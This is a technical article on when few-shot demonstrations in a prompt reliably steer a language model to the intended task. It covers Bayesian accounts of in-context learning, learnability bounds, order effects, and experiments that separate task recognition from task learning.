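# When demonstrations in a prompt reliably steer a language model to a task

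## What it means to steer a model with demonstrations

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. Developers pretrain the model by running it over a large body of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that turn input into output, until it predicts well. A user then supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. If the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, the model will often perform the same task on a new case, even though its weights don't change. Adapting to a task from the content of the prompt in this way is called in-context learning.

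A worked example of this kind, an input paired with an output, is a demonstration. The new input that comes after the demonstrations, and that the model has to answer, is the query. Suppose an editor wants to sort film reviews by whether the critic liked the film, and writes this prompt:

> Review: A heist farce with a joke in every scene, and nearly all of them land. Label: positive
>
> Review: Three hours of courtroom drama, perhaps twenty minutes of it worth seeing. Label: negative
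>
> Review: The best-written romantic comedy in years. Label: positive
>
> Review: A war film with fine costumes and no plot. Label: negative
>
> Review: A warm, quick, very funny wedding comedy. Label:

The first four reviews are demonstrations and the fifth is the query. The editor hopes for the continuation "positive", and will probably get it.

Steering a model with demonstrations, as practised today, goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had 175 billion weights and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. At the time, researchers usually adapted a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged and gave GPT-3 a verbal instruction with no demonstrations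 ("zero-shot"), a single demonstration ("one-shot"), or as many as fit in its window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

Brown and colleagues' result on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, better shows what demonstrations can do. Nothing in a bare passage marks the missing word as the last one, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones before the query. GPT-3's accuracy reached 86.4%, against 76.2% zero-shot with a different layout. With only one solved exercise, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none. The solved exercises showed GPT-3 that the task called for exactly one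 closing word; they could hardly have improved its English. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether in-context learning ever goes further than this and produces a skill that pretraining did not.

GPT-3 was a base model, meaning it had only been pretrained. Most people now use post-trained models, and the difference affects how demonstrations work. A base model continues text rather than answering, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the example of a small base model that responds to an instruction with more text of the same kind. Post-training adds supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate good responses to instructions, and usually a stage that rewards responses people prefer or answers a program can verify. Demonstrations suit a base model because a list of solved cases is a pattern to continue. With a post-trained model,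 the user can just ask, and Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) observe in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* that today's prompts mostly describe tasks rather than demonstrate them.

Base and post-trained models can also give different weight to the same evidence. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a human or an AI had written a text. The prompt stated what share of the texts were by AI, and this share was varied. An ideal observer would shift its odds by exactly the amount that share implies. The base models shifted theirs by less than that, and most of the post-trained versions by more. This is indirect evidence, because a stated proportion is not a demonstration, but it is a good reason to check which kind of model an experiment used before applying its result to the other.

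### Intended task, inferred task and output

The editor's prompt has a flaw. Both positive reviews are about comedies and neither negative review is, so the demonstrations fit the rule "positive if the film is a comedy" just as well as they fit "positive if the critic liked the film".

A task here means a rule that relates inputs to outputs, together with the kind of inputs it applies to. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) use essentially this definition in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, where each task has its own input distribution and mapping. The intended task is the one the editor wants done, which here is sorting by sentiment. The inferred task is the one that best accounts for the model's answers to new queries once the demonstrations are in the prompt. It summarizes behaviour over many possible queries, and it might be sorting by sentiment, sorting by genre, or a blend of the two. The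 output is the single label the model produces for one query.

| Query | Label if the task is sentiment | Label if the task is genre |
|---|---|---|
| A warm, quick, very funny wedding comedy. | positive | positive |
| A dull, shapeless biography of a general. | negative | negative |
| A slapstick comedy without one laugh in it. | negative | positive |
| A submarine thriller, superb from start to finish. | positive | negative |

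The editor's query is in the top row. The correct answer is "positive", but the editor can't tell from that answer which task the model inferred. Testing more well-liked comedies and badly reviewed dramas wouldn't help, however many the editor tried.

The answer might even come from an output bias, a pull towards certain answers that does not depend on the inferred task. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. If the editor had put a positive review last, this bias alone could have produced the right label for the wedding comedy.

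With a label like "positive", a capable model would most likely sort by sentiment, since nobody marks comedies as "positive". But many archives store such labels as 1 and 0, which don't give that hint. Genre and praise also overlap in ordinary IMDb film reviews, as Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) found in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to edit reviews so that the sentiment flipped and as little else as possible changed. A neural classifier trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on other originals but 55.7% on the edited ones, not far above guessing, and mentions of genre were among the cues that had misled such classifiers. Unlike a prompted model, those classifiers learned by changing their weights, but they also learned from far more reviews than a short prompt holds, so four demonstrations leave more room for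 the same mistake.

### The mixture formula

The distinction between task and output has a compact mathematical form. Write $x$ for the query, $y$ for a possible answer and $t$ for a possible task. Then

$$P(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{t} P(y \mid x, t)\, P(t \mid \text{prompt}).$$

In this formula, the probability of an answer is the sum, over all tasks, of the answer's probability under each task times that task's weight given the prompt. That weight, $P(t \mid \text{prompt})$, is the task posterior. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) centres on this formula, with an integral in place of the sum and "concepts" in place of tasks. One of its examples is a prompt that states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Many continuations would make good English, but GPT-3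 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On the Bayesian account, this is because the two complete sentences have moved the posterior towards the task of giving nationalities.

Some invented numbers show how the formula applies to the reviews. Let sentiment have a posterior weight of 0.7 and genre 0.3, and let each task give probability 0.95 to the label it calls for. For the wedding comedy both tasks call for "positive", so the probability of "positive" is

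$$0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.95.$$

Swap the two weights and the result is still 0.95. Whenever two tasks assign an answer the same probability, their weights drop out of the sum, which is the exact sense in which the editor's correct answer is uninformative. For the slapstick comedy without a laugh, "positive" has probability 0.05 under sentiment and 0.95 under genre, and the mixture is

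$$0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.32.$$

With the weights swapped it is 0.68, so the posterior matters a great deal here. This can still go unnoticed, because in the 0.32 case a model set to output its most probable label will correctly answer "negative" despite the 0.3 of weight on the wrong task. You could detect that weight only from the probabilities or from repeated random samples from the model.

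The formula describes an ideal predictor, and real models may depart from it. Tong and colleagues treat the Bayesian predictor as a theoretical reference and represent the actual model's departure from it with a separate error term. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model might select the single most probable hypothesis and answer from that alone, instead of averaging over all of them. In the example, selection would lower the probability of "positive" for the failed slapstick from 0.32 to 0.05. It would also make the model's behaviour change abruptly rather than gradually when further demonstrations changed whether sentiment or genre was more probable.

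### What counts as reliable steering

Demonstrations steer a model reliably when its accuracy on the intended task is near the best achievable, its results stay stable when someone redraws, reorders or reformats the demonstrations, and it answers disagreement queries correctly. Disagreement queries are those for which rival tasks give different answers. This is a stricter standard than getting the right label for one query.

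The accuracy requirement refers to the best achievable level because few tasks allow perfection. Some reviews are so mixed that careful readers would label them differently, and no method can predict those labels every time. Statisticians call the error that remains even for an ideal predictor the Bayes error rate. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) built a formal definition on it in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. A family of tasks is learnable in context if, for any tolerances $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, enough pretraining data and enough demonstrations ensure that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

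$$\text{error of the prompted model} - \text{Bayes error rate} \le \epsilon.$$

The error is the share of new queries that the model answers incorrectly, and the probability is over the random draw of both the pretraining data and the demonstrations.

Stability is a separate requirement because a user normally has just one prompt, which may work badly even when average accuracy is good. Zhao and colleagues took sets of four labelled film reviews and tried every order of each set on a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, which is near chance, to 93.4%. The definition from Wies and colleagues allows a small share of randomly drawn sets of demonstrations to fail. It doesn't cover changes of format, because it fixes in advance how the prompt joins inputs to outputs.

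Newer models and longer prompts have reduced the effect of demonstration order but not eliminated it. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) finds that in binary classification, order matters most with very few demonstrations, and its effect fades quickly as their number grows. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) confirms that pattern for tasks that need no reasoning. But for reasoning tasks with written-out solutions as demonstrations, it finds that accuracy varied more across five random orders of the same set as the set grew.

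Disagreement queries need their own requirement because a prompt can pass every check of accuracy and stability and still fail on them. Suppose the editor draws sixteen demonstrations and 500 test reviews from the archive of a magazine that liked every comedy it covered and nothing else, with positive reviews labeled 1 and negative ones 0. A model that sorts by genre will score as well on the test as one that sorts by sentiment, because both rules give the same label to every review in the archive. The score also holds when the editor redraws the demonstrations, shuffles them, and changes "Review" to "Text". Then reviews arrive from a second magazine, including some negative reviews of comedies, and the model labels all of those 1. If they make up 3% of the reviews, overall accuracy falls by only about three points, which the editor may mistake for noise.

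The formal definition would not have revealed this either, because Wies and colleagues draw the test queries from the same distribution as the demonstrations. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built prompts from positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, then scored models only on queries where the two candidate rules, sentiment and subject, gave different answers. The editor could do the same, or could include a badly reviewed comedy among the demonstrations. Both remedies require the editor to have thought of genre as a competing rule.

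Such a mistake does little harm in film reviews. It does more harm when the demonstrations show which requests to refuse or which transactions to flag, and when the most important cases differ from those the prompt's writer had at hand. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also worries that whatever a model picks up from its context after training could erode the safeguards that training put in place. In the *Learning Theory* part of its Alignment Project research agenda, AISI asks whether theory can explain the sample efficiency of in-context learners (for prompting, how many demonstrations they need), how well they generalise, and how they behave out of distribution, on inputs unlike those they learned from. It lists this among the questions on which it knows of no prior work. That seems too pessimistic for sample efficiency, since Wies and colleagues had already proved that, under certain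 assumptions about pretraining, the number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially as the tolerances shrink. Their theorem offers no guarantee for queries from outside the demonstrations' distribution.

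## When demonstrations identify the intended task

For an ideal predictor, Bayes' rule determines how demonstrations change the task posterior in the mixture formula. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of the intended task against a rival by a likelihood ratio, which is the demonstration's probability under the intended task divided by its probability under the rival. If the odds start at 1 to 99 and each demonstration is three times as likely under the intended task as under the rival, the odds after $n$ demonstrations are $3^n$ to 99.

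| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior of the intended task | 1% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 21% | 45% | 71% | 88% | 98.5% |

Suppose the intended task has a prior probability of 1%, and each demonstration is about three times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. The intended task is then still unlikely after three demonstrations but nearly certain after eight. If this likelihood ratio were 1, the posterior would stay at 1% regardless of the number of demonstrations. The prior matters less than one might expect, because it enters the calculation once, while each demonstration multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. Passing 95% takes 7 demonstrations from a prior of 1% and 16 from a prior of one in a million.

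This calculation assumes that pretraining gave the intended task some prior probability, that the demonstrations favour that task over its rival, and that each demonstration provides independent evidence, so the ratios multiply. It also assumes that the language model answers roughly as a predictor applying Bayes' rule would, although nobody programmed it to do so.

Real demonstrations don't all carry the same weight, so the theory works with an average. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

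$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{o} P(o)\,\log\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}.$$

This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the data come from $P$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If each demonstration is three times as likely under $P$ as under the other distribution, the average is about 1.1 nats per demonstration.

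Suppose the intended task for the editor's film reviews is sentiment, the alternative is genre, and each rule gives probability 0.95 to the label it calls for. A well-liked comedy leaves the odds between the two unchanged, because both rules call for the same label. A badly reviewed comedy labelled "negative" multiplies the odds in favor of sentiment by 0.95/0.05, or 19. One label in twenty is noise and divides the odds by 19 instead, so reviews on which the rules disagree add an average of 2.65 nats to the log odds. If a tenth of the demonstrations are reviews of this kind, the average across all demonstrations is 0.265 nats, and moving from even odds to a 95% probability of sentiment takes about eleven demonstrations.

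### Why pretraining would teach a model to infer tasks

Xie and colleagues argue that a model trained only to continue documents learns to carry out this kind of inference because documents are coherent over long stretches. An encyclopedia biography, for example, tends to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that infers the type of document early will predict the rest better. A prompt full of demonstrations then triggers the same inference.

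Their mathematical version generates each document in two steps. It first draws a latent concept at random, which represents the task. A hidden Markov model then produces the text by moving through a chain of unobserved states, each depending only on the one before and emitting one token. The concept determines the probabilities of moving from state to state.

A prompt does not look like such a document. It strings together $n$ demonstrations, each with $k-1$ input tokens and one output token, and puts a delimiter such as a line break between them. After "Albert Einstein was German" comes "Mahatma Gandhi", where a biography would have gone on to "physicist". Every task therefore gives the whole prompt a very low probability, the intended one included. What matters is how the tasks compare. Write $t^*$ for the intended task and $t$ for a rival. The rival's posterior weight, relative to that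 of $t^*$, is its relative prior multiplied by $e^{\,n\,r_n(t)}$, where

$$r_n(t) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(\text{prompt}\mid t)}{P(\text{prompt}\mid t^*)}$$

is the average log-likelihood ratio. In the opening calculation it was $-\log 3$. Whenever it settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

The awkward joins between demonstrations complicate this, because a rival task might happen to make them less improbable than the intended task does. Xie and colleagues therefore require a margin. The intended task is distinguishable if, for every rival $t$,

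$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(t^*\,\|\,t) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side sums the evidence within one demonstration token by token, where $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the expected divergence between the prompt's distribution over its $j$-th token and the rival's. The right side has two terms that allow for mismatch with pretraining, one for the unusual way a demonstration starts and one for the delimiter. If the condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible answer as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity.

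Both sides of the inequality refer to a single demonstration, so adding more demonstrations cannot make a failing prompt satisfy it, but making them longer can. If each join subtracts 2 nats and each token adds 0.5, demonstrations of three tokens fall short however many there are, while demonstrations of five tokens pass. The input counts towards the total as well as the output, so the kind of text in a demonstration can also help to identify the task.

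The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so demonstrations can still work when it fails. For rival tasks too similar for the demonstrations to separate, Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$, because tasks that produce nearly the same text also produce nearly the same answers. This holds for queries that resemble the demonstrations. Similarly, the editor's confusion of sentiment with genre was harmless on the first magazine's archive but caused problems on reviews from elsewhere.

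### Testing the account on synthetic text

To test whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Each of five concepts generated an equal share of the documents. The researchers trained Transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They tested both on prompts with 0 to 64 demonstrations of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, using 2,500 prompts per setting. They counted the most probable output as correct so that a perfect score was possible.

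Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations, as the theory predicts. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50, a 4-layer Transformer reached 60.2% and a 16-layer one reached 84.7%. Extra demonstrations did not improve accuracy when the pretraining text came from a single concept instead of a mixture, or when it contained every possible transition between tokens in random order. The pretraining text had to include several distinct tasks, each running through a whole document, because variety alone was not enough.

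When Xie and colleagues made the text more predictable and raised the number of concepts to 12, the model was more accurate with no demonstrations than with a few. Accuracy recovered as more demonstrations were added. They suggest that the unfamiliar layout of a prompt interferes with the model's predictions at first, which would fit GPT-3's lower accuracy on LAMBADA with one demonstration than with none. The explanation is plausible because the joins between examples are most disruptive where ordinary text is most predictable, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

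A closer check on the opening calculation comes from Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, who turned Bayes' rule into a formula for the whole learning curve. Suppose the intended task gives each demonstration probability $a$ and its rivals give it $b$. The expected probability of the next demonstration is then

$$w_n\,a + (1-w_n)\,b, \qquad \text{where} \qquad \frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \frac{\rho_a}{\rho_b}\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{Kn}.$$

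Here $w_n$ is the posterior of the intended task after $n$ demonstrations, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the priors. $K$ lets a demonstration count for more or less than one unit of evidence. Arora and colleagues trained small Transformers on GINC data, fitted the formula to the first 5% of each curve, and predicted the remaining 95%. The normalised error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three formulas with no Bayesian derivation. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, matching the equal shares in the training data, and $K$ tended to rise with the length of the demonstrations.

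When they fitted all four formulas to the entire curves, however, the errors were nearly the same, so the shape of a curve alone is weak evidence for Bayesian inference. Because $K$ is a free parameter, the Bayesian formula can also fit a network that updates faster or slower than Bayes' rule prescribes. The recovered priors are stronger evidence because the fitting did not force them to match the data.

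### A guarantee for a finite number of demonstrations

A result about infinitely many demonstrations is little help to someone writing five. Wies and colleagues supplied the finite version. They prove that a model can meet their definition of learnability in context with amounts of pretraining data and demonstrations that both grow only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. They do not need hidden Markov models. Any mixture of tasks will do, given four assumptions:

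- With enough pretraining text, the model's probability for every next token comes within any chosen tolerance of the true one.
- A line break nearly separates what comes before it from what comes after. Under any one task, multiplying the separate probabilities of two passages gives the probability of the joined text to within a factor between $c_1$ and $1/c_1$, where $c_1$ is at most 1.
- Under every task, every token has a probability above some $c_2 > 0$ in every context, so no odd join can give a prompt probability zero.
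- Every task has a prior of at least $c_3 > 0$.

From the second and third assumptions they derive a bound on how well a rival can account for the prompt. If the number of demonstrations $n$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\frac{P(\text{prompt}\mid t)}{P(\text{prompt}\mid t^*)} < \exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(t^*\,\|\,t) - 8\log\frac{1}{c_1c_2}\right]\right).$$

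The rival's share decays exponentially in the number of demonstrations if the bracket is positive. For this, Wies and colleagues' lemma on the decay of rivals requires the KL divergence to exceed $8\log\frac{1}{c_1c_2}$, while their main theorem mentions only $\log\frac{1}{c_1c_2}$. The stricter threshold is the correct one, because both the bound above and the main theorem rely on the proof in the appendix.

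The proof must show that the intended task beats its rivals and that the model picks the right label. For the second part, Wies and colleagues use the margin, the difference in probability between the best label and any other. Given enough demonstrations, the prompted model's margin is at least half of the task's own margin, minus $1-c_1^2$ to account for the imperfect separation at line breaks. The main theorem therefore requires the task's margin to be at least $4(1-c_1^2)$. If the two labels have probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, the margin is 0.9, so $c_1$ must be at least 0.88.

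The number of demonstrations that suffices is polynomial, but it can be enormous. The probabilities of all tokens sum to 1, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $c_2$ must be below 1/50,000. Each demonstration must then provide more than 86 nats to meet the strict threshold, as much evidence as 79 demonstrations provide in the opening calculation. If each demonstration has 100 tokens and carries 100 nats, the formula in the appendix gives about 5,600 demonstrations for 95% confidence, though one would be enough under the simple odds calculation. The proof assumes the worst possible loss at every join, so it shows how the requirement grows but doesn't give a sensible number of demonstrations to use in practice.

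The guarantee still holds when someone randomly flips the labels in the prompt. A label is one token, and by the third assumption, exchanging one token for another can change a demonstration's probability by at most a factor of $1/c_2$, which is less than the proof already allows for. The inputs alone must therefore be enough to identify the task, and the model then applies the labels that pretraining attached to it. If the editor deliberately reversed every label, wanting "negative" for films that critics liked, the model would still answer "positive" under these assumptions. The theorem covers recognising a known task and does not guarantee that demonstrations can teach a new mapping. Wies and colleagues support this reading with experiments in which random labels barely lowered accuracy.

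### Support, distinguishability and independence

The intended task must have a prior above zero, a requirement called support. In the theory, no number of demonstrations can make up for a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Xie and colleagues tested this requirement by prompting a 4-layer Transformer with demonstrations from five concepts absent from its training data, and in-context learning failed. When the intended task lacks support, a Bayesian predictor's posterior concentrates on whichever supported task gives the demonstrations the highest average log probability, so the predictor can assign very high probability to the wrong task.

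It is hard to say how far this carries over to large models. A network trained on five artificial concepts has little to combine, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen tasks by applying familiar operations, such as copying or reordering, to new material. They also point out that it is difficult to test whether large-scale pretraining data included a given task. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that work on the Bayesian account rested on synthetic data or pure theory and left open how language models retrieve such concepts.

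Wies and colleagues use a demanding form of distinguishability, which two tasks cannot meet if they take the same inputs and differ only in the label, as sentiment and genre do when the reviews come from one archive. Only the final token distinguishes such tasks. Because no token's probability is below $c_2$, that token contributes less than $\log\frac{1}{c_2}$ to the KL divergence, which is below both the strict threshold and the looser one. The finite guarantee therefore covers distinguishing film reviews from recipes or legal questions, but never one labelling of film reviews from another.

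That is a limit of the proof, since the simple odds calculation separates sentiment from genre with a few well-chosen reviews. But in practice, many of the tasks a model could mistake for the intended one will be of this kind. A prompt full of film reviews shows that the task involves film reviews, but not which property of the reviews determines the label. The only evidence for that comes from demonstrations on which the candidate rules disagree.

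Multiplying the ratios works only if the demonstrations are roughly independent once the task is fixed. People who write prompts often violate this condition by accident. Suppose the editor's five demonstrations are one review with a word or two changed each time. A predictor that treats them as independent and multiplies their ratios will reach a posterior of 71%, which is too high, because the five contain little more evidence than one, which would have given 2.9%.

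The theorems also need the model to treat demonstrations as nearly independent, and ordinary text does not teach this well. A value of 0.88 for $c_1$ means that the passage before a line break can change the probability of the passage after it by at most about 14%, for any two passages. Names and phrases recur within a document, so the actual change must often be far larger. Reordering the demonstrations gives a way to measure the problem, since independent pieces of evidence should add up to the same total in any order. When Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of sets of four demonstrations on GINC, accuracy within a set varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. Their theory allows for some of this variation, because a hidden state can carry over from one demonstration to the next, but it assumes that this effect is bounded and does not estimate its size.

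### How closely language models match the ideal predictor

The theorem from Xie and colleagues assumes that the model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly, so any two networks that met this assumption would give identical answers. On GINC, the 16-layer Transformer and an LSTM predicted held-out text about equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35, but with the smallest vocabulary the Transformer scored 84.7% on prompts and the LSTM 95.8%. A network can evidently approximate the pretraining distribution well on ordinary documents and still depart from it on prompts, which are rare in those documents.

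Transformers can do much better than that. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports training small transformers on problems where the exact posterior was known and the models could not memorise the answers. Their predictions came within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits of the exact posterior. But the training rewarded precisely this inference. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the result from Xie and colleagues is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

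Researchers have mostly tested pretrained models on coin flips, for which the correct posterior is easy to compute. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that deviations come mainly from badly calibrated priors. This would fit the theory, since a skewed prior changes the starting odds but not the rule for updating them. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips one turn at a time and asked them to predict the next. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. If these errors persist over many flips, a skewed prior is very unlikely to be the cause. The wording of the question might be, because the best prediction for a coin that lands heads three times in four is "heads" every time, and a model's probabilities may reflect that best guess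 rather than its estimate of the coin's bias.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* offers some evidence that models select one hypothesis instead of averaging. Given a repeating pattern of heads and tails, GPT-3.5 at first continued with random-looking flips and then switched sharply to repeating the pattern. The switch is also compatible with averaging, because each flip that fits a fixed pattern is twice as likely under the pattern as under a fair coin. An averaging predictor would therefore raise the probability it assigns to the pattern from 10% to 90% in six or seven flips.

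The most direct attack on the Bayesian account came from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. Let a model read 50 flips of a coin and give a probability that the next is heads. Then let it make up 25 more flips, feeding each back into the prompt, and give a probability for the flip after those. Averaged over many runs, the two figures should agree, because invented flips carry no information about the coin. In symbols, for any $m \ge 1$,

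$$P(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n) = P(Z_{n+m}=z \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n).$$

This is the martingale property. It holds whenever a predictor treats the observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable predictions are equivalent to Bayesian predictions about a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. A model that violates the martingale property therefore cannot be making such predictions.

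Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using prompts that stated that the draws were independent and identically distributed. They generated 200 continuations per setting and compared them with those of a Bayesian predictor. On coin flips, most models passed when the continuations were half as long as the observed data, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures became more frequent when the continuations were twice as long as the data, and at ten times the length the open models' predictions drifted steadily towards 1. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution, GPT-3.5 passed a test that every other model failed, but its outputs were less spread out than any Bayesian predictor with the right model of the data could have produced. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only post-trained models tested, generally did worst.

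These results rule out the claim that in-context learning is exact Bayesian inference over independent draws. They are weaker evidence against a Bayesian account of steering, where the model reads the demonstrations and answers one query without adding invented data. The short continuations come closest to this case, and most models passed the coin-flip test on them. Xie and colleagues did not assume exchangeable demonstrations. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the theory's other assumptions bring it close to a model that makes this assumption. A predictor trained on documents might also reasonably allow for a list of flips turning into something else. It would then fail the test even though its predictions about documents were Bayesian.

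Defenders of the Bayesian account now mostly defend it as an approximation. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) treats a language model as approximating an exchangeable distribution, so the hidden task is a convenient description that need not correspond to anything in the network. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also applies a Bayesian account to the behaviour of large models. An approximation is enough for describing the inferred task, because that task is defined by how a model treats new queries.

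Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models don't exactly match Bayesian predictors. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, they measure the resulting loss in predictive accuracy as the KL divergence between the Bayesian prediction and the model's. For two Qwen2.5 models given 256 random binary digits, the divergence was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction, after the researchers mixed a 1% share of uniform guessing into the models' probabilities. At 0.020 bits, the model gives the actual next digit about 1.4% less probability, on average, than the Bayesian predictor does.

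People seldom write 256 demonstrations, and the model's predictions match the Bayesian ones less closely when there are few. On sequences made up of four possible symbols, the 7-billion-weight model's predictions, averaged over different orders of the same symbols, diverged from the Bayesian ones by 0.116 bits after four symbols and by 0.005 bits after 256. Even after four, they were much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to one that copies the observed frequencies. The Bayesian description therefore still applies at the numbers of demonstrations people usually write, though it is least accurate there.

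Chlon and colleagues also measured the effect of order. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they gave the 7-billion-weight model eight demonstrations in 16 random orders. Averaging its predictions over the orders changed accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference within the noise. However, an exam question in a familiar format leaves little doubt about the task. An average can also hide one order that performs badly, like those that Zhao and colleagues found for film reviews with a smaller and older model.

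## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

The Bayesian account explains how demonstrations could pick out a task that a model already knows, and its guarantee for finite prompts holds even when labels are flipped. If language models worked only this way, the editor could use demonstrations to call up sentiment analysis but never to teach the magazine's own labelling scheme. Brown and colleagues left open whether models can also learn new tasks in context, and from 2022 researchers tried to find out by altering the labels in demonstrations.

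Task recognition means using demonstrations to pick out a task already learned in pretraining. Task learning means using them to acquire an input-output rule that pretraining did not supply. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned this distinction into an experiment. By their definition, a model that only recognises a task treats the demonstrations' inputs as one collection and their labels as another, and it makes no use of which label goes with which input:

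$$P(y \mid x, (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)) = P(y \mid x, \{x_1,\dots,x_n\}, \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}).$$

A pile of film reviews and a pile of the words "positive" and "negative" suggest sentiment analysis however someone pairs them up. A model that has to learn the task needs the pairs. Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of label:

| Setting | Label on a glowing review | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
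| Correct | "positive" | recognition and learning |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | recognition |
| Abstract | a symbol such as 1 or 0, used consistently within the prompt | learning |

Prompts in the abstract setting also contained no wording that described the task. Each prompt used a new assignment of symbols, because even digits carry associations, such as "0" with "negative".

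The experiments tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, accuracy was clearly above guessing but stayed roughly flat as the models grew and the prompts lengthened. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about ten points with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, while large ones improved steeply with more demonstrations. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Accuracy with abstract labels improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

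The settings separate the two abilities less cleanly than the table suggests. A Bayesian predictor choosing between two known tasks, such as sentiment and genre, still needs the input-label pairs to tell which one applies, and random labels destroy that evidence. Abstract labels leave much of the task familiar, since a model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to learn which symbol stands for which. That takes one bit of information with two labels and about 9.5 bits with six, because six labels can be assigned in 720 ways.

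### Do the labels matter?

The dispute began with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model was run with two methods. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, and the channel method compares the probabilities of the input given each label. On 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

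Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task type they tested, these kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct demonstrations. In the fourth, classification with GPT-J, performance fell by nearly ten points. Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the direct method. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels are available, what the inputs are like and how the text is laid out, which is close to a description of pure task recognition.

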